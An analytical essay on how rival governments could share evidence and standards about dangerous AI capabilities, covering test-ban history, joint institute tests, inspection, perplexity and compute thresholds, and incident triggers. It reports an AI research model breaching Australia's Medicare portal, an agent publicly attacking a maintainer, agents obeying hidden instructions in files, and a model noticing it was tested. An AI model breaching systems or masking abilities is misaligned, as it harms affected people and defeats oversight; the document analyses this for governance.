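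The episode also made later, correct warnings less credible. In February 2022 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told the Council that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and acknowledged that some people remembered earlier intelligence that had proved wrong. Several European governments doubted the warning until the invasion began a week later.

### How scientists measured the trust problem in the test ban talks

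In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would sign a nuclear test ban and then secretly test underground. They sent scientists to Geneva that summer to work out what a monitoring network could detect. The experts, from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War, concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships would have a good chance of identifying explosions of five kilotons (about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb) or more. They expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year to still look like explosions of that size, so inspectors would have to visit some sites.

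American underground tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, and American scientists raised the estimate from five kilotons to about 20. Soviet negotiators objected to reopening a settled question. But both sides were now arguing about a number, and in 1960 the United States proposed banning only underground tests large enough to detect.

The remaining dispute was about inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that summer banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own equipment. It did not ban underground tests.

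A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but in the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They ratified the treaty two years later. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the experiment as a precedent for AI.

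Today a global network of more than 300 stations can detect explosions of about half a kiloton. Better detection has not brought a full test ban. The US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty that created the network, and the treaty is still not in force. For smaller explosions, governments have to rely on trust. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a small secret test in 2020, and the network's operators said they had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion.

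The experts in Geneva had an advantage that AI testers lack, because an underground explosion shakes instruments in other countries whether or not the country responsible cooperates. A model in a guarded data centre gives outsiders no sign of what it can do. Satellite photographs of the building give a rough idea of how much computing it could hold, but a rival can learn more only if someone grants it access.

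### What the AI safety institutes tested together

The nearest thing to a shared monitoring network for AI is a group of ten government testing bodies, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Their *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) calls for tests that outsiders can repeat and leaves each member free to apply its own rules to the results.

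The network has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of hacking and multilingual safety in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. In the third exercise, Britain led the part on hacking and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singapore part. Two unnamed models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests in which a file contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%.

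The institutes agreed much less on how to mark the answers. Two other AI models judged every run, and then people did. The better AI judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one case an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI judges classed the request as harmless. People also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent should send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

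Each model attempted each task once in each language. Even if every verdict had been right, a score of 46% on 156 tasks would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. A gap between two languages could also come from the translation or the annotators.

These institutes are on good terms, and they treated the exercise as a way to improve their methods. Rivals who disagreed about a quarter of the verdicts could each dismiss any result they disliked. To avoid some of this disagreement, Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on how to judge ambiguous cases before the test begins, much as the Geneva scientists decided what would count as a detectable explosion before anyone signed a treaty.

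It also matters who runs the model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced what each member did in all three exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but no record shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. The documents do not show whether either country wanted to. An institute that doesn't run the model can read everything the agent did, but has to trust the lead about which model did it. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office all ran their own tests in the third exercise, so they can better defend the results at home.

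The network has lost some momentum. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later one. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, says it will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. China has never been a member, so the exercises show how friendly governments can compare evidence, which is easier than comparing it between governments that distrust each other.

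### Tests that a rival can repeat

If a developer publishes a model's weights, any government with enough computing power can download the model and test it in private. This is the simplest way around distrust because the government doesn't have to take anyone's word for the results. In September 2025 the American centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way and reported that attackers could hijack them much more easily than leading American models. The US commerce secretary presented the results as a comparison with an adversary's AI, which made them easy for Chinese officials to dismiss. Chinese researchers who doubted the results could still repeat the public tests on the same weights.

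The method favours the United States, because China's leading developers often publish their weights while the strongest American models are closed. It also lags behind the frontier. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open models three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. As with tests of last year's models, a finding of danger probably applies to the stronger models too, but a reassuring result is little evidence that they are safe.

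### Inspection under secrecy

For closed models, the main proposal is a "double-blind" test. The developer loads its model into a sealed computing system, and an inspector loads the questions. The system runs the test and releases only the scores both sides agreed to share. The inspector can't copy the model, and the developer can't see the questions, so it can't train the model to pass.

According to Singapore AISI, researchers know such systems are possible, but engineers still have to build efficient ones, and nobody has settled how much access each kind of test requires. More access gives better evidence but also exposes more secrets. An inspector who can only send an AI model questions and read its answers may miss abilities that a deeper examination would find.

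An honest inspector could also get the wrong answer. When the testing organisation Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it might be in a test. It did so often enough that Apollo decided its results could not show whether the model was really well behaved. A sealed system run by foreign inspectors might look even more like a test to a model.

Someone would also have to carry out the inspections. Singapore seems a plausible host, since its government already brings American and Chinese researchers together, but either side could come to see it as favouring the other. A team with members from both countries would avoid that problem, but each government would worry about what the other's inspectors were learning.

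### Proof by mathematics and hardware

Technical verification means checking a specific claim about a model or a computer without trusting whoever made the claim. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish it from evaluation, which looks for new information. For example, finding out what data a developer used to train a model is evaluation, while confirming the developer's claim about that data is verification.

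One tool is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that anyone can calculate from a file. The code changes completely if a single number in the file changes. A developer could give a rival the fingerprint of a model's weights before a test, and an inspector could later confirm that the developer was still using the same model, without showing the rival the weights. Another tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets one party convince another that a statement is true, such as that a certain model produced a certain answer, while revealing nothing else. These proofs are still very slow for large models.

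Other proposals rely on chips that could record how much computing a training run used. Singapore AISI suggests that companies or even governments could use such mechanisms to prove they are keeping their commitments without exposing private information. These records could support a limit on computing power, but they would not show whether a model is dangerous.

Rivals would have to build verification tools together or at least accept each other's, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that one side might hide a "verification backdoor" that let it fake compliance. They propose publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over each other's territory using sensors of an agreed resolution, after the host had inspected the aircraft. The United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so even a well-designed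 check that has worked for years can end if relations get bad enough.

| Method | What it can show a rival | What the rival must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | How a chosen model did on agreed tasks | That the lead institute ran the model it named |
| Replication on public weights | What that model can do, in the rival's own tests | Whether closed models are more dangerous |
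| Inspection under secrecy | A closed model's scores, without its weights or the questions | The inspector, and that the developer supplied its strongest model |
| Technical verification | That a specific claim is true, such as the computing a training run used | The chips and software that produce the proof |

### What rivals might be willing to share

In April 2025 and again in May 2026, Singapore's government invited more than 100 researchers and officials to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The participants included staff from American and Chinese universities and companies. They spoke for themselves, not their governments, so their reports are evidence of what experts think states could safely share.

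*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) and the 2026 report both describe "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing information. They compare these areas with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus exchange safety information while competing for the same customers. The 2025 report lists risk thresholds, records of serious incidents, lessons about managing risk, and warnings that a new system could help criminals. The 2026 report adds the safety of open models, whose risks cross borders.

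The 2026 report excludes areas of sensitive intellectual property. The 2025 report says that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive, because a rival could use them to strengthen its own models. In a harmless example from Bucknall and colleagues, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals could cooperate most easily on verification and shared protocols, and less easily on evaluations.

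Experts think governments could share a warning about a dangerous capability, but perhaps not the method that revealed it. Without the method, the receiving government would have little way to check the warning, much like the Security Council when Colin Powell presented US intelligence on Iraq in 2003.

Hacking may be the easiest area in which to share convincing evidence, because software flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm. If an American agency gave China the details of a serious flaw that a model had found in widely used software, Chinese engineers could confirm within hours that it was real. They would still have to trust the agency's claim that a model had found it without much human help, and the agency would lose a flaw it might have wanted to exploit. Evidence about biology is harder to check, because confirming that a model's instructions for making a virus are correct would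 mean making the virus.

### Where these methods fail

All of these methods depend on someone choosing which model to test. A fingerprint can prove that the tested model is the one on sale, but not that the company has no stronger model in reserve. Checks on computing power could reveal a large undeclared training run, but only if they covered nearly all of the world's advanced chips.

Results also go out of date quickly. Sixteen months after the network's third exercise, a review by Adan and colleagues found no fourth. At the rate Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the hacking ability of AI models would have grown about tenfold in that time. Geneva's scientists had a milder version of this problem. New data overturned their estimate within months, but the explosions they wanted to detect were not getting harder to detect every year.

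A government may also dismiss a finding simply because a rival produced it. In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training their own models on the American models' output. China called the accusation "groundless", as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Much of the evidence for the copying would be in American companies' private usage records, which Chinese officials can't inspect, so outsiders can learn very little from the denial.

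State B, from the earlier example, needs a likelihood ratio of about 25 to act, but its one-in-ten suspicion of a rival's laboratory cuts the ratio for that laboratory's report to less than 5. If B's own staff took part in the test and the suspicion fell to one in a hundred, the same report would have a ratio of about 17. Alternatively, a second report from another laboratory, which B suspected just as much but for unrelated reasons, would bring the combined ratio to about 22. Repeating the test in the first laboratory would not help, because a laboratory willing to lie about the first result would also lie about the repeat.

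The most persuasive tests may therefore be the ones a government runs on its own country's models. American testers who found a dangerous ability could describe the test to their Chinese counterparts, who could try it on Chinese models and keep the results to themselves. Chinese officials would then be relying on their own scientists. The Americans would have to reveal their testing method and might never learn the results, but that may be acceptable if the aim is to make the Chinese government take the danger seriously.

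## What could a shared evidence standard for dangerous AI capabilities look like?

A shared evidence standard would be an agreement among governments on how to recognise a dangerous AI capability and what to do when they find one. It has to settle what testers measure, how strongly each result counts as evidence, who has the burden of proof, who decides, what follows from the decision, and when somebody reviews it.

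Governments do not have to agree on all six. Suppose two towns share a lake, test its water with the same kit, and accept that a certain bacteria count means about one swimmer in thirty will fall ill. At that count, the town that depends on summer visitors puts up a warning sign, and the other closes its beach. The towns agree on what to measure and what a reading means because their scientists can answer those questions together. Each council can decide the rest because it has its own beach and bears its own losses.

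Two states could agree on the likelihood ratio of a failed AI test, meaning how much more likely the failure is if the system has the dangerous capability than if it doesn't, while each keeps its own threshold for acting. They would still have to bargain over any measure that needs both of them, but neither could refuse by disputing how strong the evidence is.

Existing proposals differ mainly in what they measure: incidents, dangerous abilities, how well a model predicts text, or the computing used to build it. The choice is partly political, because some measures would apply to one country's models sooner than another's.

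### Eight questions about an incident

The most detailed proposal for incidents comes from Gomez and colleagues. They started with 27 candidate criteria from AI law, incident databases and the rules of fields such as health and finance, and reduced them to eight, which officials would apply in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, for example because it was military?
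3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights get out, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require other countries' help?
7. Did it do permanent damage in one country that affects others?
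8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems may share?

If the answer to question 3 is yes, the incident goes straight to international coordination, which Gomez and colleagues call "escalate", even if nobody has been harmed. Otherwise, an incident generally escalates only if the harm is severe (level 4 or 5) and spreads across borders. A near miss, or a milder incident that matters abroad, leads to an "alert", in which governments share information or offer help. Officials discard all other incidents.

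Question 3 does not require harm to have occurred, because the developer usually sees such an event first and cannot see what follows. A company that discovers a thief has copied its model will not know what the thief does with it. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that by the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene.

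Gomez and colleagues tried the questions on ten real incidents.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese-linked hackers using an AI coding tool; mass production of sexualised deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; a Russian-linked network planting disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
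| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; a school shooting after OpenAI allegedly failed to pass on a warning |

Excluding the school shooting is the easiest decision to defend. OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the user's violent conversations, but AI did not cause the attack and no other country needed to respond. The Israeli systems were excluded because AI rules commonly exempt military uses. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own and defer to existing law. This makes the questions easier for governments to accept but leaves out some of the uses that rivals fear most in each other.

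The ricin case is harder. Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot, nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Question 3 is meant to catch AI help with such weapons early, but officials reach it only after answering question 1, and in the first week of an investigation they may not know what a suspect asked a chatbot. Because the framework already records how confident officials are that AI was a cause, it could send doubtful weapons cases to "alert" instead of discarding them, so that developers would at least search their records.

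The deepfake case shows how much depends on judgment. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about 6,700 such images an hour at its peak. One image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but Gomez and colleagues escalated the case by treating the images as a single incident. By the written definitions of their severity scale, however, the case reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, and the scale has no rule for adding categories together.

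The same researchers designed the questions, chose the incidents and did the scoring, as they acknowledge. Nearly all ten incidents were also prominent enough to be worth documenting, so the exercise can show which serious cases the questions miss, but not how many false alarms they would raise over everyday failures. A random sample from an incident database, scored separately by officials in several countries, would test for both missed cases and false alarms, much as Haustein's invented outbreaks tested the health regulations.

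### Warnings before the danger point

Incident criteria help only after something has gone wrong. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, proposed thresholds that apply before a model has caused harm. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao named red lines that no AI system should cross. They included a system copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, and a system carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses.

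In Venice that September they added early-warning thresholds, levels of ability suggesting that a model may be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to present a safety case, an argument with evidence strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe. This would move the burden of proof to the developer before the model became dangerous.

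The warning level should be further below the red line the faster the ability is growing and the longer governments take to respond. Suppose they need a year. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows nearly sixfold in that time, so the warning level should be about a sixth of the dangerous level. At AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, about a third would have been enough. AISI made the two estimates only three months apart, so a warning level fixed in a treaty could soon be too high.

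This calculation works only if testers can place both the model and the red line on the same scale. They have something like that for hacking, because they can estimate how long a task would take a skilled person. Nobody has a comparable scale for an AI system seeking power, which was another of the Beijing red lines. The scientists did not speak for their governments, and like the ministers in Seoul, they left the numbers to others. Still, the scientists' agreement suggests that China and the West could agree on which abilities to watch.

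### A limit on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI proposed a number in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

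log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 90% would score 0.11. Lower scores are better. Researchers also call this score the pretraining loss.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

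Eight days later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew, but developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards before passing each one, so they would bear the burden of proof, as they do above an early-warning threshold.

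Perplexity has advantages for a shared standard. A developer can measure it before giving a model further training, and no one has to guess which dangerous ability to test for. It can also show when progress speeds up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a research group that studies the abilities of AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in less than seven weeks instead of 11 months, so the whole drop could happen between meetings of a committee that met every three months.

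OpenAI measured these scores on a small collection of its own computer code, so other companies cannot reproduce them. Scores are also hard to compare across companies because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each giving it a total log-probability of −90. If one model splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their scores are 0.69 and 0.50, and the second company appears to be far beyond the window that the first has only just entered. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of texts.

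### Jared Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's pretraining curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit on pretraining loss alone would have serious drawbacks.

One problem is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan's point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As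 Measure of Intelligence*, observes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

A developer could also make its score worse on purpose without making the model much weaker. Kaplan thinks the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, however capable it was. Auditors would spot this trick, but there are subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether a change in training counts as cheating.

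Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching models to pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this worry because a company that later broke the limit, or a thief who stole the unused methods, could advance very quickly. They still favour the proposal, since a temporary delay has some value and companies could improve a standard once they had one.

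Kaplan would also track the finished model's abilities, how well it evades monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports some related figures, including how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. These measures are closer to the dangers governments care about, but harder to define so that two companies would apply them identically.

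Both companies have a commercial interest in the choice of measure, and by Davidmanheim's argument a limit per token would have bound Anthropic first. These interests do not weaken Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's own models illustrate it. Perplexity seems better suited to a notification trigger than to a limit. If crossing 0.70 only required a developer to tell governments and invite testers, the developer would gain little by distorting its score.

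### What Claude's training figures do to computing thresholds

The European and Californian rules use training thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations, respectively, to decide which models they cover. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier of what AI can do.

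According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company trains efficiently, which makes the recommendation more credible than if it burdened only competitors.

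EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports Sacks's objection that a threshold of 10^25 operations, which he says is about a hundredth of what leading models use, could impose costs on smaller developers and help richer ones. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the largest models may well use around 10^27 operations while other very capable ones use less than 10^26. The burden on a small company also depends on what the threshold triggers, since a short registration form costs much less than an outside audit.

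The figures matter more for agreements that inspectors would verify by monitoring large data centres. Nvidia's H100 chip, running at about 40% of its top speed, does some 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days, while a run of 10^25 would need only 2,900. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites, of which there are many more. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for most proposed international agreements. A commenter cautions that Anthropic was describing only most of its models, so the strongest may still exceed 10^26.

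Any fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated. If developers needed a third as many operations each year to reach the same ability, one that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. Such a threshold is still useful as a first filter, but it needs an expiry date and a second trigger, based on what models can do, to catch models it misses.

### An illustrative scale

The following scale is illustrative, and no government or research group has proposed it. It combines the ideas above with lessons from the older disputes. Each step requires more evidence than the one before because a mistake would do more damage.

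| Step | Evidence required | Who carries the burden | Who decides | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notify** | An event on a short list, such as an AI system entering a computer without permission, or a model reaching an early-warning level | The developer must report, but nobody has to prove danger | Nobody, since the duty is automatic | The list, every six months |
| **Test jointly** | A report specific enough for a second team to check | The state that asks must explain its concern, and the developer must supply the model | Any state that received the notice | A result expires after six months |
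| **Take provisional measures** | One independent result about ten times as probable if the danger is real | The state taking the measure, and afterwards a developer that wants it lifted early | Each state for itself | The measure lapses after 90 days unless the state has looked for better evidence |
| **Restrict** | Two such results from teams that do not share a method or a government | The states that want the restriction | All pivotal states together | Every year, and it ends unless they renew it |

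The third step borrows from Article 5.7 of the trade agreement on food and plant measures but replaces its "reasonable period" with a fixed one. Test results expire after six months because hacking ability would more than double in that time at the rate AISI estimated in February. This mainly affects reassuring results, since findings of danger stay valid for longer.

The scale lets a reluctant state take a smaller measure before it is ready to restrict. Suppose state B again starts at 1% and could lose 1,000. A provisional measure, such as requiring developers to watch risky tests as they run, would cost B 15 and cut the risk by 20%, so it is worth taking if B puts the danger above 7.5%. After one result with a likelihood ratio of ten, B puts the danger at about 9% and takes the measure. If full restriction were the only option, B would still do nothing. A second independent result of the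 same strength would raise B's estimate to about 50%, and B would restrict.

However, adding the milder measure raises B's threshold for the full restriction from 20% to about 28%, because moving from the milder measure to the restriction costs B another 85 and removes another 30% of the risk. Between 20% and 28%, a graded scale would give state A less protection than a simple choice between restricting and doing nothing. A graded scale is therefore more useful if dangers emerge gradually than if the evidence jumps from faint to overwhelming.

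The likelihood ratios are also the weakest part of the scale. To know that a dangerous model is ten times as likely to fail a test as a harmless one, testers would have to run the test on models they already know to be dangerous and on models they already know to be harmless. For hacking, they could approximate this by building practice models with and without a particular skill. For an AI system escaping human control, the ratio would be little more than an expert's judgment, and governments should treat it as such.

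### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model got into a restricted website holding statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model reached individual patient records. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the model accessed public and non-public files.

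The first two of Gomez and colleagues' questions are easy here, because an AI agent caused the breach and the portal was civilian. The outcome depends on what counts as loss of control in the third question. If entering a government system without permission counts, the case escalates at once. If loss of control requires something more drastic, such as an agent that nobody can shut down, officials continue to the later questions. The closest of the ten test cases, in which an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer, led only to an alert.

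Under the narrower reading, the harm would be well below level 4, since the files were mostly statistics. The case would still become an alert, because the breach was close to a near miss and revealed a weakness that other systems might share. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, officials would also have had reason to group the two incidents under question 4. So either reading leads to at least an exchange of information, although hardly anyone was harmed and the European and Californian definitions would probably not have covered the incident.

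The eight questions do not include a deadline for the exchange. The illustrative scale lists entering a computer without permission as an event to report, and a sensible deadline would be 24 hours, as in the health regulations. Under these rules, OpenAI would have told Services Australia and the American government when the model got in, how it did so, which files it opened and whether it still had access. The American government would then have told the other members of the testing network, which includes Australia, leaving out technical details that would help attackers.

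The deadline would run from when OpenAI noticed the breach. If someone had been watching the model as it worked, the notice would have reached Canberra by 19 June. If OpenAI had found the breach only later, while searching old records, the notice would also have come later, but it would have revealed that nobody was watching. Either way, OpenAI would have had to send the notice before it could finish a long internal review.

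With earlier notice, Services Australia could have checked its own logs while the traces were fresh. Those logs matter because OpenAI's records show only what its model did, not everything that happened on the server. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the breach may have affected three other government systems, which officials could have examined in June. Other developers would have learned that a research model might attack real websites about five weeks before OpenAI's July disclosure, though it is less certain that they would have changed their tests.

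After the notice, Australia could have asked for a joint test in which its own testers and an American team replayed the task with the internet disconnected, as Anthropic and AISI later did with their incidents. If the model attacked in most of the replays, Australia could have required OpenAI, for an initial 90 days, to monitor its research models as a condition of doing business in the country. The evidence would not have justified restricting the model, because one minor breach and a set of replays of the same task are not two independent results.

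A duty to report does not ensure that the recipient acts on the report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses officials' emails and texts to describe delays in Canberra as well. The government made the breach public about two weeks after OpenAI's notice, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised it in a speech at the United Nations. A standard should therefore also set a deadline by which a government that receives a notice must warn others who may be at risk.

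### Gaming the triggers

Companies adapt to fixed thresholds. If the threshold is 10^25 operations, some developers will stop just short of it, and if it is a test score, they may train the model to do badly on it. The best response is to publish the rule but keep the test questions secret, use several measures at once, and let auditors probe the model. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to see whether it has hidden abilities.

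Notification triggers are harder to game because they refer to events that either happened or did not, such as an agent entering the Medicare portal. A developer can still stay silent, and Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer often holds nearly all the evidence and has the least reason to report it. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from outside organisations with the power to report incidents, which would help if other companies did the same. There is no good solution for a model that a government develops in secret, since no outsider will be there to report anything.

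### False alarms

Early triggers will produce many false alarms. Suppose one model in 100 has a dangerous ability, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 9% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 98, only nine of them dangerous. That is a good reason not to restrict models after one test, but it is tolerable if a flag only leads to another test. Retesting those 98 with an independent test of the same quality would flag about eight dangerous models and eight harmless ones. Even the strictest step on the scale would therefore sometimes restrict a harmless model, though the yearly review limits how long that mistake can last.

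When governments overreact to alarms, others become less willing to raise them. In June 2026 Washington cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models because of one disputed bypass, which gave other companies a reason to keep quiet about their own flaws. Aviation deals with a similar problem by investigating near misses without assigning blame. Governments could likewise promise not to punish a developer on the basis of its own prompt report. But a government that learned of a grave danger this way would probably break the promise, and companies know it, so the promise is adequate only for minor incidents.

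### Vague triggers

A vague trigger is ineffective because everyone can interpret it to suit themselves. "Loss of control" is so vague that the Medicare breach could count as either an emergency or a minor incident. OpenAI's idea of setting limits relative to human ability has the same weakness, since AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

The most practical remedy is an annex of worked examples whose answers governments agree on before a real case arises. Officials split almost evenly on some of Haustein's invented outbreaks, so examples would help most with borderline cases. If governments had agreed beforehand that an agent entering a restricted website counts as loss of control, nobody would have needed to debate the Medicare case.

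Worked examples help less when the harm has no clear beginning. OpenAI has reported that about 500,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Treating this as an incident would trigger a constant response. Gomez and colleagues propose instead that regulators measure the usual rate and respond when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud. Companies define these harms differently and no baseline has been agreed, so for now there is no adequate trigger for them.

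### States that ignore the standard

The United States and China could refuse to sign a shared standard, or sign one and disregard it. Smaller states still have some leverage over notification, because they can make reporting a condition of selling AI services in their markets. Australia would not need Washington's permission to require OpenAI to report any break-in by its models, including research models it never sells. If the European Union imposed the same condition, most large American developers would probably comply, because that would be easier than leaving the European market.

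Joint tests are harder to impose, but the method from the last section, in which each government runs a shared test on its own country's models, requires less of a rival than admitting inspectors would.

None of these replies is enough for restrictions. If a pivotal state refuses, no wording in the standard can make the restriction work, and the other states would have to pay or pressure it to join. If that failed, they could take only the measures that work without it, such as fixing their own software faster and limiting which AI systems may connect to hospitals and power grids.
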